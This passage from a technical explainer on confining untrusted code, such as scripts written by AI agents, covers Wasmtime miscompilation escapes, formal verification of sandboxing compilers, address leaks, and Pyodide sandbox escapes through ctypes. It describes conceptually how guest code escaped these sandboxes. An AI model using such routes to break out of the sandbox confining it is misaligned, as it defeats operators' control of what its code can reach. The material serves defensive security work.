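A *miscompilation* occurs when a compiler emits machine code that does something other than what the source program specifies. Many miscompilations do the host no harm. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* includes one from 2023, in which Wasmtime miscompiled an instruction that shifts the bits of two numbers at once. Guest code that used the instruction got wrong results, as it might from a badly written handler in Monty. A miscompilation becomes an escape when it changes which address the code uses.

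### The address checked and the address used

Wasmtime's default compiler, Cranelift, had a bug of this kind on 64-bit ARM processors, which power most phones and many servers. These processors have a load instruction that shifts an index left by a fixed number of binary places, adds a base address, and reads memory at the resulting address. When a program does these steps separately, Cranelift tries to merge them into this one instruction. The instruction allows only certain shifts, so Cranelift first has to check the shift amount. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), that check was wrong, and Cranelift sometimes merged steps that did not fit the instruction.

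The result could be an address much further away than the program had asked for. As a simplified decimal example, suppose the calculation should keep only the last six digits, so that 3,000,024 becomes 24. The compiled code then does this:

```
checked = position calculated correctly             (24)
if checked is outside linear memory: trap
load from the position the merged instruction uses  (3,000,024)
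```

The check passes for position 24, but the load reads position 3,000,024. Because of this mismatch, a guest program could read and write any of the host's memory.

The escape was possible only if the module used a 64-bit linear memory and the host ran Wasmtime without its mitigations for Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors start instructions before they know whether the program needs them. With the mitigations on, Cranelift did not produce the faulty kind of load, although they were not designed to prevent this bug. An operator could lose the mitigations without meaning to, because Wasmtime turns them off automatically when the operator turns off *signals-based traps*, the setting that lets the runtime rely on processor faults to catch bad memory accesses.

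A sandbox escape reported in 2023 worked without unusual settings. In an ordinary module, the index and offset of a memory access add up to less than 8 GiB, which fits in 33 bits. On x86-64, the processor family in most PCs and servers, Cranelift could instead compute a 35-bit address, which reaches up to 32 GiB past the base. Wasmtime's default layout at the time protected at most 6 GiB, so a guest's loads and stores could reach the host's memory.

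Guest code can also escape when the compiler works as intended but the runtime does not meet the compiler's requirements. In 2022, Wasmtime's developers fixed such a flaw in the *pooling allocator*, which reserves memory for many modules in advance. If an operator limited modules to zero pages of memory, the allocator set up a memory layout that did not meet those requirements. The compiled code relied on the required layout instead of checking bounds itself, so guest code could read and write out of bounds.

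### The April 2026 release

On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed the ARM flaw and eleven others in versions 24.0.7, 36.0.7, 42.0.2 and 43.0.1. The Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, reports in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) that this was the largest set of advisories the project had ever published at once. It was three times the total for 2025 and doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

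Developers from Mozilla, the University of California San Diego, Akamai and F5 had found eleven of the twelve flaws with language models in a three-week search. Their system used several agents to read Wasmtime's source code for different processors and compilers, then tried to reproduce each suspected bug. They focused mainly on the code where mistakes would matter most, which was the machine code generation in both compilers and the parts of the runtime that use `unsafe` Rust. They made most of the findings in the first week and found nothing new in the third. The search also found many minor bugs with no security impact. A user found the twelfth flaw in ordinary use. It was a use after free in the interface that host programs call, and guest code could not trigger it.

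| Part of Wasmtime | Critical | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch compiler | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cranelift compiler | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| String handling | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other runtime code | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Winch is a newer compiler that runs only if operators select it. Its critical flaw let a guest reach host memory on either side of the guest's linear memory, with or without guard regions, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-34987*. The finders demonstrated the flaw on 64-bit ARM. Winch made the same wrong assumption on x86-64, but the flaw may not be reachable there. Of Winch's other flaws, one recorded a 32-bit result as a 64-bit value, one let a valid module crash the host on any processor, and one could leak host data to the guest.

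Cranelift's second flaw affected x86-64 machines with an older set of processor instructions turned off. An instruction that copies one number into two places loaded eight more bytes than it needed. This could crash the host or load data from outside the sandbox, although the guest could not see that data.

The string flaws were in the runtime. WebAssembly's Component Model lets modules written in different languages call each other and exchange strings. Wasmtime copies each string from one module's linear memory to the other's, and converts it if the two modules store text differently. Like any host function, this code has to check every position and length that a module gives it.

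One string flaw came from a bounds check that counted the two-byte units in UTF-16 text but treated the result as a number of bytes. A string of 1,000 units takes up 2,000 bytes, so if one began 1,000 bytes before the end of linear memory, the check would pass and the host would read 1,000 bytes past the end. In the default configuration, this crashes the host process, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Wasmtime* (2026).

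Another string flaw let a hostile module make the host write text of the module's choosing up to 4 GiB from the start of linear memory. Before copying a string, the host has the receiving module allocate space and return its address, which Wasmtime did not check. Wasmtime's default reservation covers the full 4 GiB, so such a write should normally hit unusable addresses and cause a crash. With a smaller reservation, it could overwrite other memory. RustSec's *Out-of-bounds write or crash when transcoding component model strings* (2026) scores the flaw 6.1 out of 10, mostly because of the crash. The third string flaw was a missed alignment check that could make the host panic.

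Neither critical flaw affected hosts that used Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common setup in production. The Bytecode Alliance says this setup also gets the most scrutiny, which is probably part of the reason. But these hosts were exposed to the string flaws if they ran components, and the 2023 sandbox escape occurred on this setup.

### Gaps in the testing

Wasmtime's developers already used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures. Their fuzzer checked that valid strings arrived correctly but never tried invalid ones. The Bytecode Alliance says fuzzing with invalid strings could conceivably have found all three string flaws. Checking that invalid programs fail properly is harder than checking that valid programs work, but a sandbox depends on it because attackers supply invalid input.

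Wasmtime's developers did not continuously fuzz it on 64-bit ARM either, because the Google service they rely on has no ARM machines. They fuzzed ARM code only occasionally, while changing it. They do not know whether continuous fuzzing would have caught the ARM flaws. They plan to fill both gaps and to require a model-assisted search before any new feature gets the project's highest level of support.

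Three weeks after leading the April repairs, Alex Crichton announced a fix for a host panic that occurs when a module requests an enormous table (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30*). The fix also went into the older version 36 series, so the flaw was probably present during the search. In May, the project fixed a high-severity flaw that let a guest empty a file the host had write-protected (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*). RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) scores a later file-access flaw 8.8. Two advisories of 31 July were rated low, including OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0223* (2026), which concerns interrupted operations that could corrupt the runtime's internal state. In late October, a group of flaws let malicious components crash the host, and stack.watch's *Wasmtime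 Bytecodealliance Wasmtime* gives 48.0.6 and 49.0.3 as the first fixed versions.

### Proving the compiler correct

*Formal verification* replaces testing with a mathematical proof, checked by a program, that a property holds for every input.

Cranelift translates WebAssembly into an internal language, then uses *lowering rules* to turn patterns in that language into machine instructions. One of these rules merged the ARM load. Before 2026, researchers had built a formal model of the rules, verified them, and published the work at peer-reviewed conferences. The Bytecode Alliance listed this verification among the project's existing safeguards in the same post that announced the escape.

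Wasmtime was running different rules from the ones that had been verified. The bug entered in version 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the verification model to include that version's changes. When the developers updated it, the verification flagged the bug that the language models had found.

This is good evidence for the method even though the developers already knew about the bug when they reran the check, because a proof checker's result does not depend on what its user expects. If they had kept the model up to date, they could have caught the bug before release. They now intend to add the verification to Wasmtime's repository so that it runs on every change to the rules.

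Verified lowering rules could have prevented at most two of the twelve April flaws, because only two were in Cranelift. The proof did not cover Winch, string handling or the allocator.

### Compilers designed around a proof

Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) set out to show that a compiler's output always stays in the sandbox, a narrower goal than showing that the compiler always translates programs correctly. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* describes two compilers that meet this goal in different ways.

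The first, vWasm, works in three stages. A frontend translates WebAssembly into an internal form and optimizes it, a sandboxing pass confines the resulting code, and a printer writes it out as x86-64 assembly, almost line by line. Only the sandboxing pass has a proof. Bugs in the frontend don't break the confinement, because the pass makes whatever code it receives safe.

The proof uses a model of the processor with a status that stays `AllOk` until the program does something invalid, such as accessing memory outside its own. In simplified form, the theorem is:

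```
for every program c and every number of steps n:
    after n steps of sandbox(c), the status is AllOk
```

The theorem assumes that the program starts in a valid state, at a valid place in its code, with a sandbox of reasonable size. To prove it, the researchers divided the emitted code into groups of instructions. They showed that guest code can enter a group only at its start and leave only at its end, so it cannot jump past a check. They then showed that if the status is `AllOk` at the start of a group, it is still `AllOk` at the end. Every run is a sequence of such groups, so the status never changes.

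Where possible, vWasm confines addresses much as Wahbe and colleagues did, so an out-of-bounds access reaches the guest's own memory instead of causing the trap that WebAssembly requires. The researchers accepted this because it simplified the proof and could harm only the guest.

The order of the stages matters for flaws like the one on ARM. Cranelift's faulty rule chose the load instruction after the compiler had decided which address to check. In vWasm, only the printer runs after the sandboxing pass, and it has no optimisations that could make a load use a different address from the one checked. However, vWasm emits code only for x86-64, so its output could not have run on the affected machines.

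Their second compiler, rWasm, translates a WebAssembly module into Rust source code, which the ordinary Rust compiler then compiles. A declaration at the top of the source makes Rust reject the program if it contains any `unsafe` sections. Linear memory becomes a resizable Rust list, and an access past its end panics. If rWasm makes a mistake, the guest may compute a wrong answer, but its code still has to obey Rust's memory rules. This argument needs no formal proof, and the researchers call it "informally" proven.

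vWasm took about two person-years to develop and rWasm one person-month. On 30 numerical programs, rWasm's output was on average 3% to 26% slower than that of three widely used systems, including Wasmtime. The output of a fourth, WAVM, was almost twice as fast as rWasm's. vWasm's output ran two to three times as fast as interpreted code but 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than other compilers' output. Turning off the confinement changed its running time by only 0.2%. Nearly all the slowdown came from vWasm's simple frontend, which others could improve without changing the proof.

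rWasm's main drawback was compilation time, which averaged 137 seconds per test program, compared with 16 for vWasm. An operator could accept that for a copy of CPython that is compiled once and reused for every script, but hardly for a program that a model has just written.

A fuzzer found more than 15 errors in vWasm that made programs compute wrong results. None affected the sandbox, as one would expect if the proof covers only confinement. The researchers also left out timing attacks, excessive use of resources, and host functions that grant too much access.

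### Checking the output instead

A proof about a compiler has to be redone when the compiler changes. A verifier like the one Wahbe and colleagues described avoids this by inspecting the finished machine code. Google's Native Client, an earlier system for running compiled programs in web pages, also worked this way, and RockSalt later supplied a formally verified checker. Both relied on a special compiler that emitted code in an easily checked form.

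VeriWasm, another formally verified checker, worked without that help on the output of Lucet, an ordinary optimising WebAssembly compiler. In 2021 an optimisation bug allowed an escape from both Lucet and Wasmtime, and VeriWasm failed to detect it. Bosamiya and colleagues attribute this to how VeriWasm's specification modelled signedness, which is whether the processor reads a group of bits as possibly negative. The same 32 bits can mean 4,294,967,295 or −1, and as a position, −1 lies just below linear memory. The proof was valid for the processor as specified, but the real one behaved slightly differently.

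Any verified system can fail this way, including vWasm. Its designers reduced the risk by having it emit only a small set of simple instructions, which are easier to model correctly than everything an optimising compiler might produce. A checker needs a new version for each type of processor and may reject safe programs. Bosamiya and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

### Trusted code compared

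The trusted computing base for memory differs in kind between these systems:

| System | What has to be correct | What may contain bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | its `unsafe` sections, the code that can break their requirements, and the Rust compiler | the guest script |
| Wasmtime | every compiler stage that affects an address, the runtime's memory layout, and host-side code such as string handling | the guest module, including CPython if it runs there |
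| vWasm | the processor model, the theorem, the printer, the assembler and the proof tools | the frontend |
| rWasm | the Rust compiler | the guest module and rWasm itself |

Bosamiya and colleagues count 3,526 lines in the processor model and printer that their vWasm system depends on, and 3,607 in its sandboxing pass, which the proof covers. Their other system, rWasm, has 3,693 lines, none of which need to be correct for the sandbox to hold. But it relies on the Rust compiler, a far larger program, so rWasm's line count is a poor measure of how much code an operator has to trust. The researchers did not claim that either system's trusted code was safer, because the two sets of code have almost nothing in common.

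Running CPython inside WebAssembly means trusting the runtime instead of CPython's C code. Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of it in two directories alone. The runtime handles a language simpler than machine code. In 2022, WebAssembly had fewer than 200 instructions, while x86-64 has between about 1,500 and 6,000, depending on how one counts. But WebAssembly has grown since then, and some of the April flaws were in newer features such as 64-bit memories and components.

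The kind of code probably matters more than the amount. Wasmtime and Monty are both written mainly in Rust, and Rust's checks turned three of the April flaws in Wasmtime into panics. Both critical flaws were in the machine code Wasmtime emits, which those checks do not cover. Monty emits no machine code, but its own code has had much less testing.

### What advisory counts can show

Security advisories show that a kind of failure can happen and where it has happened. Wasmtime's developers have repeatedly disclosed memory-access flaws since 2021, so even a mature, carefully written runtime does not always keep guest code in bounds. Advisories are much less useful for judging how many flaws remain or which of two systems is safer.

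GitLab lists 3 advisories for the main Wasmtime package in 2021, then 7, 4, 5 and 3 in the years from 2022 to 2025, and 16 in the first months of 2026. Twelve of those 16 were published on one day, after the model-assisted search. The Bytecode Alliance says the models found flaws that had been there for a long time, so the 2025 count was low mostly because few of the existing flaws had been found by then.

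Where the developers searched also affected which flaws they found. They concentrated on compilers and `unsafe` code, and half of the twelve advisories concern the compilers. The two high-severity flaws in the following months were in file access, which had not been a focus. Counting only the April advisories would have made file access look safer than the compilers.

Projects also differ in what they count. Wasmtime treats a guest that makes the host panic as a vulnerability, while the second Hack Monty round paid nothing for crashes. How Wasmtime handles a bug also depends on its level of support for the affected feature. On the day of the April release, Crichton moved a report of a sandbox escape from the private security channel to the public bug tracker because the feature involved, stack switching, did not yet have the project's highest level of support (alexcrichton, 2026, *wasmtime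 / issue #13028 Stack-switching crash with traps*). Counts of advisories therefore omit this escape. Severity labels can also vary with the version of the standard scoring system. OSV's *JLSEC-2026-1360* (2026) rates the ARM flaw 7.8 (high) under one version and 9.0 (critical) under the next.

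## Leaked addresses and emulated pointers

To exploit a memory error, an attacker usually needs to know the address of something in the program's memory. Operating systems make this harder with *address randomisation*, which puts a program's memory at unpredictable addresses when the program starts. Much of that protection is lost if guest code can learn a real address, and interpreters have often revealed addresses through ordinary language features.

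### Four kinds of pointer

An *emulated pointer* is the value that stands for a memory address inside guest code. A WebAssembly module can read such a value and replace it with any number, but a Python script normally cannot, because Python has no operation that turns a number into a reference to an object. However, the interpreter stores references internally, and a memory error may let the script read or overwrite them.

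Suppose a list of temperatures lies at host address 1,000,000,001,040, in a region that starts at 1,000,000,000,000. It is also entry 3 in the sandbox's table of objects. The sandbox could refer to the list in four ways:

| Representation | Value | What reading it reveals | What a forged value reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw host address | 1,000,000,001,040 | where the list lies in the host's memory | any usable address in the process |
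| Offset from a hidden base | 1,040 | where the list lies within its region | only the region, if the sandbox limits the offsets |
| Index into a table | 3 | the entry's number | another entry, or an error |
| Typed handle | 3, list | the entry's number and type | another list, or an error |

A raw address is the fastest to use because it requires no further calculation. With an offset, the sandbox adds the base address, so it never has to expose that address to guest code. Linear memory uses offsets, which is why its 64-bit indices need checks.

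An index adds a step, because the sandbox must look up the real address in a table that guest code cannot write to. A forged index can still select an object that the guest should not have, so the table protects the host's memory better than it protects the objects listed in it. If handles are typed, a forged one can select only objects of the same type. Some designs also put a counter in the handle and change it whenever the sandbox reuses a table entry, so that old handles stop working.

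Monty refers to most objects by an index called a `HeapId`, which Mintlify's *Heap & Resource Management* describes as an opaque identifier for an object in Monty's heap. Monty stores small values such as integers and booleans directly, so they need no identifier. A wrong index in Rust code usually does limited damage. docs.rs' *safe_gc/lib.rs*, the source of a garbage collector written without `unsafe` code, warns that a developer who fails to report a reference may get a panic or the wrong object, which is "wacky" but "still safe". Wasmtime has a similar table and warns that an index made from an arbitrary number may cause a panic.

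Indices did not prevent the escape in the first Hack Monty round, because the garbage collector's mistake changed the object behind a valid reference.

### How interpreters reveal addresses

Python's `id` function returns a number that identifies an object for as long as the object exists. In CPython, this number corresponds to the object's memory address (Real Python, *id()*). D'Aprano (2018), in *Python Memory Allocation*, points out that Python requires only that the number be unique, and that two other implementations, Jython and IronPython, count 1, 2, 3 and so on. CPython's developers could do the same, but CPython is not designed to hide its memory from the programs it runs.

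Printing an object can also reveal its address. If a class does not define its own text form, CPython prints the class's name followed by the object's address. Error messages and logs often contain such text, so an attacker can learn an address without calling `id`. A sandbox that filters CPython, such as RestrictedPython, has to block these routes as well as the ones that lead to files.

Hash tables leak addresses less directly. An interpreter uses a hash table to find dictionary entries quickly, placing each entry according to a number called its *hash*. For objects with no natural value to hash, the address is a convenient choice. Guest code may then be able to infer the address from the order in which the dictionary lists its entries.

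In *Interpreter Exploitation*, Blazakis (2010) used the term *pointer inference* for working out the address of an internal object through normal use of an interpreter, without exploiting a memory error. He demonstrated it on Adobe Flash Player, which he said was on 99% of computers with a web browser. Flash's scripting language stored every value in 32 bits, three of which gave the type. The other 29 bits held the number itself for an integer, or the address for a string or other object.

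Flash's dictionaries stored integers and objects in the same table and listed them in order of their hashes. If a script filled a dictionary with known integers and added one object, the integers listed next to the object showed roughly what its address was. The hash used only some of the address's bits, but a larger table used more of them, so the script could learn more by making the dictionary bigger. The script could do this without breaking the language's rules. The type marker did not prevent the leak because it was attached to a raw address, unlike the marker in a typed handle.

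Blazakis expected scripting languages generally to be good targets, because their objects are usually stored in memory that the interpreter manages and their libraries offer many ways to inspect those objects. He listed Python's identity numbers and the hash functions of Java and .NET as other possible sources of addresses.

A fourth kind of leak comes from *uninitialised memory*. When an interpreter releases an object, its bytes usually stay in memory until something overwrites them. If the interpreter later gives that memory to guest code without clearing it, the guest can read the old contents, which may include host addresses or another user's data. Safe Rust prevents reads of uninitialised memory, but `unsafe` code can still allow them.

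### What Monty returns

Monty supports `id`, but Pydantic's *Built-in functions* does not specify how Monty chooses the number. According to the documentation, equal strings of 2 to 15 bytes can have the same identity even if the script created them separately, so their number cannot be the address of a separate object for each string. Two different host functions with the same name also share an identity, because Monty identifies them by name.

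Monty's hashes stay the same across runs of the same build, so they cannot contain randomised addresses, which change from run to run. For objects that the host wraps and passes in, Pydantic's *Classes* says Monty routes requests by a separate unique identifier, never by `id()` or any value derived from an address.

By default, Monty prints a class instance much as CPython does, with a hexadecimal number after the word "at". That number could be a real address or an index made to look like one. A developer who needs to know which could print the same object in two fresh workers, since a real address would normally change.

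In CPython compiled to WebAssembly, `id` is safer for a different reason. It still returns the object's address, but that address is a position in the module's linear memory, so it doesn't reveal where the host put the module.

### The value of a leak in numbers

Suppose the operating system chooses a program's location at random from 2^n equally likely positions. An attacker who has to guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^n. If each failure crashes the process and the next one gets a new random layout, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

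```
1 - (1 - 1/2^n)^k
```

If each of the almost 1.5 million requests in the first Hack Monty round had been a blind guess against 20 random bits, the chance of at least one success would have been about 76%, compared with about 0.6% for 28 bits. Randomisation therefore protects well only if there are enough random bits and the operator notices repeated crashes.

A complete leak guarantees that the attacker's first guess is correct, however many address bits are random. Each bit learned from a partial leak halves the number of possible positions, so learning 12 of 28 random bits leaves 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities. Operating systems also move large blocks of a program as a unit, so one leaked address can reveal the location of everything else in its block.

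OSV's *PSF-2026-19* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a leaked address. CPython's tools for inspecting a running Python process had a flaw that let a malicious process read and write memory in a more privileged process that connected to it. The privileged process would probably crash because of address randomisation, so the attacker needed someone to keep reconnecting after each crash.

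The memory layout stays fixed while a process runs, so a leaked address remains useful until the process ends. By default, Monty's pool replaces a worker after 1,000 sessions. Pydantic recommends replacing it after every session if the callers do not trust each other, because a compromised worker could see later sessions. Replacing workers that often also limits how long a leaked address is useful.

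### Why a leak is not an escape

Even if the weather script obtains the exact address of the host's access key, it has no operation that reads from an address, and the interpreter still checks every list access. The script needs a second bug that lets it use the address.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, a program that serves language models. vLLM's error messages included the printed forms of Python objects, which contained the objects' memory addresses. An attacker could combine such an address with a memory error in an image-decoding library to run code on the server. The developers removed the addresses at four places where the program handled errors, but other responses still contained them. The database rates the severity of the remaining leak 5.3 out of 10, and without a memory error the leak gives an attacker information but no control of the server.

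However, some memory errors can be exploited without a separate leak. A missing bounds check on a list lets the guest reach neighbouring memory by its offset from the list, without knowing any address. The guest may then read an address there and use the same bug to write to it. Hiding addresses makes exploitation harder and less reliable, but confining the guest depends on the bounds checks.

### Leaks in compiled isolation

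A WebAssembly module uses only offsets, so a correct runtime gives it no host address to read. *Comparing Security in eBPF and WebAssembly* (Dejaeghere, Gbadamosi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the addresses of the runtime's own stack are hidden too. Function pointers are type-checked table indices, so a forged one either calls a different function of the same type or traps.

These rules do not stop the runtime from leaking data by mistake. Two of the flaws that Wasmtime's developers fixed in April 2026 were of this kind, and the Bytecode Alliance rated both 2.3 out of 10:

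- CVE-2026-34945 could leak host data to a guest. It affected the Winch compiler when a module used function tables with 64-bit indices, so hosts that used the default compiler were not exposed.
- CVE-2026-34988 could leak data between *instances*, which are separate running copies of modules. It affected the pooling allocator, which reuses the same memory for one instance after another.

Neither flaw let a guest write to the host's memory, which helps to explain the low scores. But the second is probably more serious than its score indicates for an operator who runs several customers' scripts in one process, because one customer's data could reach another without a sandbox escape. The first would matter more alongside a memory error, if the leaked data included an address.

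### The V8 sandbox

Chrome's V8 engine has had many memory errors, and its developers have built a defence that assumes there will be more. This defence, called the V8 sandbox, is a region of memory inside the engine. It does not replace the separate processes in which Chrome runs web pages. V8pedia's *The V8 sandbox*, a third-party guide to the engine's source code, quotes the sandbox's underlying assumption that an attacker can already change anything inside the region. The sandbox is meant to stop that attacker from changing memory elsewhere in the process.

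The region covers up to 1 TB of addresses, with 32 GB of unusable addresses on either side. Most JavaScript objects occupy a 4 GB area at the front, and the rest holds large buffers and WebAssembly memory. V8 has replaced two kinds of raw pointer:

- References between JavaScript objects are 32-bit offsets from the start of the 4 GB area. A 32-bit number cannot exceed 4 GB, so even a corrupted offset still points into the area.
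- References to objects outside the region are indices into a table that the attacker cannot overwrite from inside. Each entry holds a real address and a type, and V8 checks the type when it uses the entry.

If an attacker corrupts a JavaScript object that refers to a network connection held by the browser, a raw pointer would let them replace the address with that of any other data in the process. With a table, the attacker can only choose another entry, and the type check rejects it unless it is also a connection. The attacker might still swap one connection for another, which could matter if the two have different permissions.

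This design depends much less on secrecy than address randomisation does. An attacker who knows every address in the process still cannot write one into an offset or an index. An escape needs a second flaw, for example in the code that handles table entries or in host code that trusts data inside the region. The design adds work to each access and requires a large change to an existing engine, since any raw pointer the developers overlook could let an attacker escape.

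### Kernel pointers in eBPF

eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. Unlike WebAssembly, it lets these programs hold raw addresses. A *verifier* in the kernel examines each program before it runs, works through the possible paths and records what each register contains. It uses these records to reject accesses outside the memory that a pointer may reach, and reads of uninitialised memory.

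For users without special privileges, the verifier also enforces a rule against exposing kernel pointers. A program can use an address to reach its own data, but it cannot return the address, store it where other software can read it, or do arithmetic that would reveal it. In simplified form, the verifier treats a short program like this:

```
r1 = address of a slot on the stack    recorded as a pointer
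store 20 in that slot                  slot now initialised
r2 = value loaded through r1           recorded as a number
return r2                              accepted
return r1                              rejected: reveals an address
```

If the program skipped the second line, the verifier would reject the load on the third, because the slot might still hold data from earlier kernel code.

The rule adds no run-time overhead because the verifier checks it before the program runs. It also catches errors that WebAssembly permits. Dejaeghere and colleagues tested two C programs, one that wrote past the end of a buffer and one that read outside a buffer. The eBPF verifier rejected both, while WebAssembly ran both to completion because the accesses stayed inside linear memory.

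A mistake in the verifier can be worse than a mistake about a WebAssembly offset, because the program already holds real kernel addresses and runs with the kernel's privileges. The verifier may also reject safe programs it cannot fully analyse. Programs can call more than 200 helper functions in the kernel, and Dejaeghere and colleagues warn that some of these can leak kernel memory.

Linux exempts administrators and users with a performance-monitoring privilege from the pointer rule, since tracing tools often need real addresses. Most Linux distributions now let only administrators, or users with a specific eBPF privilege, load eBPF programs. In Dejaeghere and colleagues' words, eBPF's developers have "essentially given up on untrusted programs", which include those written by an AI agent.

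## What the host hands over

The arguments for interpreters and for compiled isolation both assume that the external calls grant no more than the host's developer intended. Memory checks cannot establish this, because the code behind each call runs on the host, outside the sandbox. *Host exposure* is whatever guest code can reach on the host through its external calls, even if every load and store stays within the guest's allotted memory.

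The host can expose too much in three ways. The developer may write a function that does far more than the task needs. The runtime may expose functions to the guest that the developer never listed. Or the developer may grant reasonable access, such as to the files in one directory, through code that fails to enforce the limit.

### A tool that reads any file

Suppose the host already keeps a file of readings for each city, and the developer replaces `get_temp` with a general tool:

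```python
def read_file(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

Only the first line of the weather script changes:

```python
celsius = float(read_file('reports/london.txt'))
fahrenheit = celsius * 9 / 5 + 32
fahrenheit
```

In Monty, the host receives the path, runs `read_file` with its own authority and returns the file's contents, and the script computes 68.0 as before. A request for the file that holds the host's access keys would go through the same steps. The interpreter would check every operation and the host would run only a function on its list, but the script would still get the keys. The same would happen in a WebAssembly runtime, where the import would confirm that the path's text lies inside linear memory, open the file, and copy the contents back within bounds.

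Neither sandbox has a memory error, but the guest can now open any file that the host can. It has regained the ambient authority that the sandbox was supposed to remove. Pydantic describes a function like this as an "unconstrained filesystem or network primitive" that the developer wrote. A function that fetches any web address is just as broad, because its requests come from the host, which internal services may trust.

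A narrower tool does the same job:

```python
REPORTS = {'london': 'reports/london.txt',
           'paris': 'reports/paris.txt'}

def read_report(city):
    with open(REPORTS[city]) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The guest's text now selects an entry in a table that the developer wrote, and never becomes part of a path. Text that matches no entry causes an error. A forged city name can therefore reach only another city's report, whereas a forged path can reach any file. Giving the guest an index into a table of objects instead of a raw host address limits it in a similar way.

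Developers can also expose too much by sharing existing code. Monty lets a host offer a group of functions as a module, and the script can use every public item in it. If a developer fills the group from one of the company's own modules, the script can also use any public function that a colleague adds later. Monty is stricter with host objects. If a permitted method returns another host object, such as the bank that holds an account, the call fails unless the developer has written a rule for wrapping that object. A script therefore cannot move from one object to the next as it can in CPython.

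### Seven products and one JavaScript layer

In August 2026, Tokarev and Pearl of the security company Cyera published *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, which described escapes from seven products that ran Python in Pyodide. The products' developers had adopted a runtime that came with over-broad functions, rather than writing such functions themselves.

CPython needs an operating system and a C library, and a WebAssembly module has neither. Emscripten, the compiler that turns CPython into Pyodide, therefore generates a layer of JavaScript that supplies substitutes. Most of them are harmless. For example, CPython's files are data structures in the JavaScript program's memory. But by default, the layer also includes functions that run text as JavaScript in the host program.

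All seven products tried to restrict the Python script, for example by blocking modules that start programs or the module through which Python normally talks to JavaScript. But `ctypes`, a standard library module that lets a script call C functions directly, was still available in every one. In Pyodide, it could reach the functions that run JavaScript. The filters had removed some Python wrappers for reaching the host but left the underlying functions available, which is a common failure of blocklists.

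The scripts escaped the sandbox by calling an import, which WebAssembly allows. The sandbox was secure only if its imports were safe, but the developers had provided one that could run any JavaScript, probably without realising it. The scripts never broke the isolation of linear memory, so they did not need a wrong bounds check or a miscompiled load, and a proof that the compiler was correct would not have stopped them.

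The program that ran the JavaScript determined what a script could do next. Node.js, the most widely used JavaScript runtime outside browsers, normally lets code open files, start programs and read environment variables, limited only by the rights of the process. Deno, a newer runtime, blocks each of these unless the operator grants permission for it at startup.

| Product | Runtime | CVE and severity (out of 10) | Response |
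|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Node.js | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | moved Python to external runners |
| Grist | Node.js | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 | moved Python to Deno with restricted permissions (version 1.7.9) |
| Terrarium | Node.js | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 | no patch; Cohere archived the project |
| smolagents' WebAssembly executor | Deno | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 | Hugging Face removed the executor |
| langchain-sandbox | Deno | none | maintainers archived the project |
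| stlite | Node.js, as an option | none | left isolation to deployers |
| cibuildwheel | Node.js | none | left isolation to deployers |

n8n automates workflows between online services, and its users can write Python to transform data between steps. Anyone who could edit a workflow could run commands as the n8n service, which held passwords and keys for the systems it connected. Grist is a spreadsheet that evaluates Python formulas on a server, so an escape could expose other documents and any credentials the server process could read.

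The AI company Cohere built Terrarium to run code written by users or language models. Cohere had limited the JavaScript objects that Python could reach through the official bridge, but `ctypes` did not use the bridge. In the configuration that Tokarev and Pearl tested, Terrarium also accepted code without authenticating the sender. The process ran in a container, which limited what escaped code could reach. Cohere fixed another flaw that Tokarev and Pearl reported at the same time (CVE-2026-5752), then archived the project without closing the `ctypes` route.

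The Deno cases show how much depends on the permissions. smolagents offered its WebAssembly executor as a way to keep generated Python out of the main program. The executor started Deno with permission to run other programs, because agents' tools might need it, so escaped code could run programs too. Hugging Face had removed the executor by May 2026. In langchain-sandbox, developers could configure Deno's permissions themselves, but Tokarev and Pearl report that one route went through Emscripten's imitation of system calls and that Deno's setting for starting programs did not govern it. If so, an operator who had refused that permission was still exposed.

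Grist's fix keeps Pyodide but runs it in a Deno process with few permissions, which limits what a script can do if it gets from Python into JavaScript. Grist did allow the process to read environment variables, so any secrets stored there would still be exposed. n8n moved the code out of the service and into an external runner, which is a more thorough change if the runner holds none of the service's credentials.

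The remaining two cases are less clear-cut. stlite packages Python data applications to run in a browser or as desktop programs. By default, its desktop version runs Python inside a browser-style sandbox. The host is exposed only if the developer selects a Node.js worker to give the application access to local directories. The danger is then a malicious application, or a malicious library in an otherwise harmless one. cibuildwheel builds and tests Python packages, often on machines that also hold the keys for publishing them. Its Pyodide platform is experimental and maintainers have to opt in to it, but if they do, a malicious test could steal a key or alter a package before release.

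Both projects replied that isolation is the deployer's responsibility. Tokarev and Pearl accept that answer for a library if its documentation is clear about it. It is reasonable for cibuildwheel, because package tests commonly run as ordinary native programs anyway, and a test that escapes from Pyodide gains little extra access. It would be a poor answer for Terrarium, whose purpose was to confine code.

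The seven escapes from seven products show that several teams independently made the same mistake, so others probably have too. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because after their first two discoveries Tokarev and Pearl searched for other projects that combined Pyodide with restrictions in Python, and they did not test every one they found.

They recommend that developers allow only the modules a task needs, remove `ctypes`, and strip the compiled file of functions that run JavaScript or start programs. Developers should then inspect the file they ship, since it may contain undocumented functions. The host program should run in its own process with few permissions, so that an oversight in the other layers does less harm.

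### Imports from an empty object

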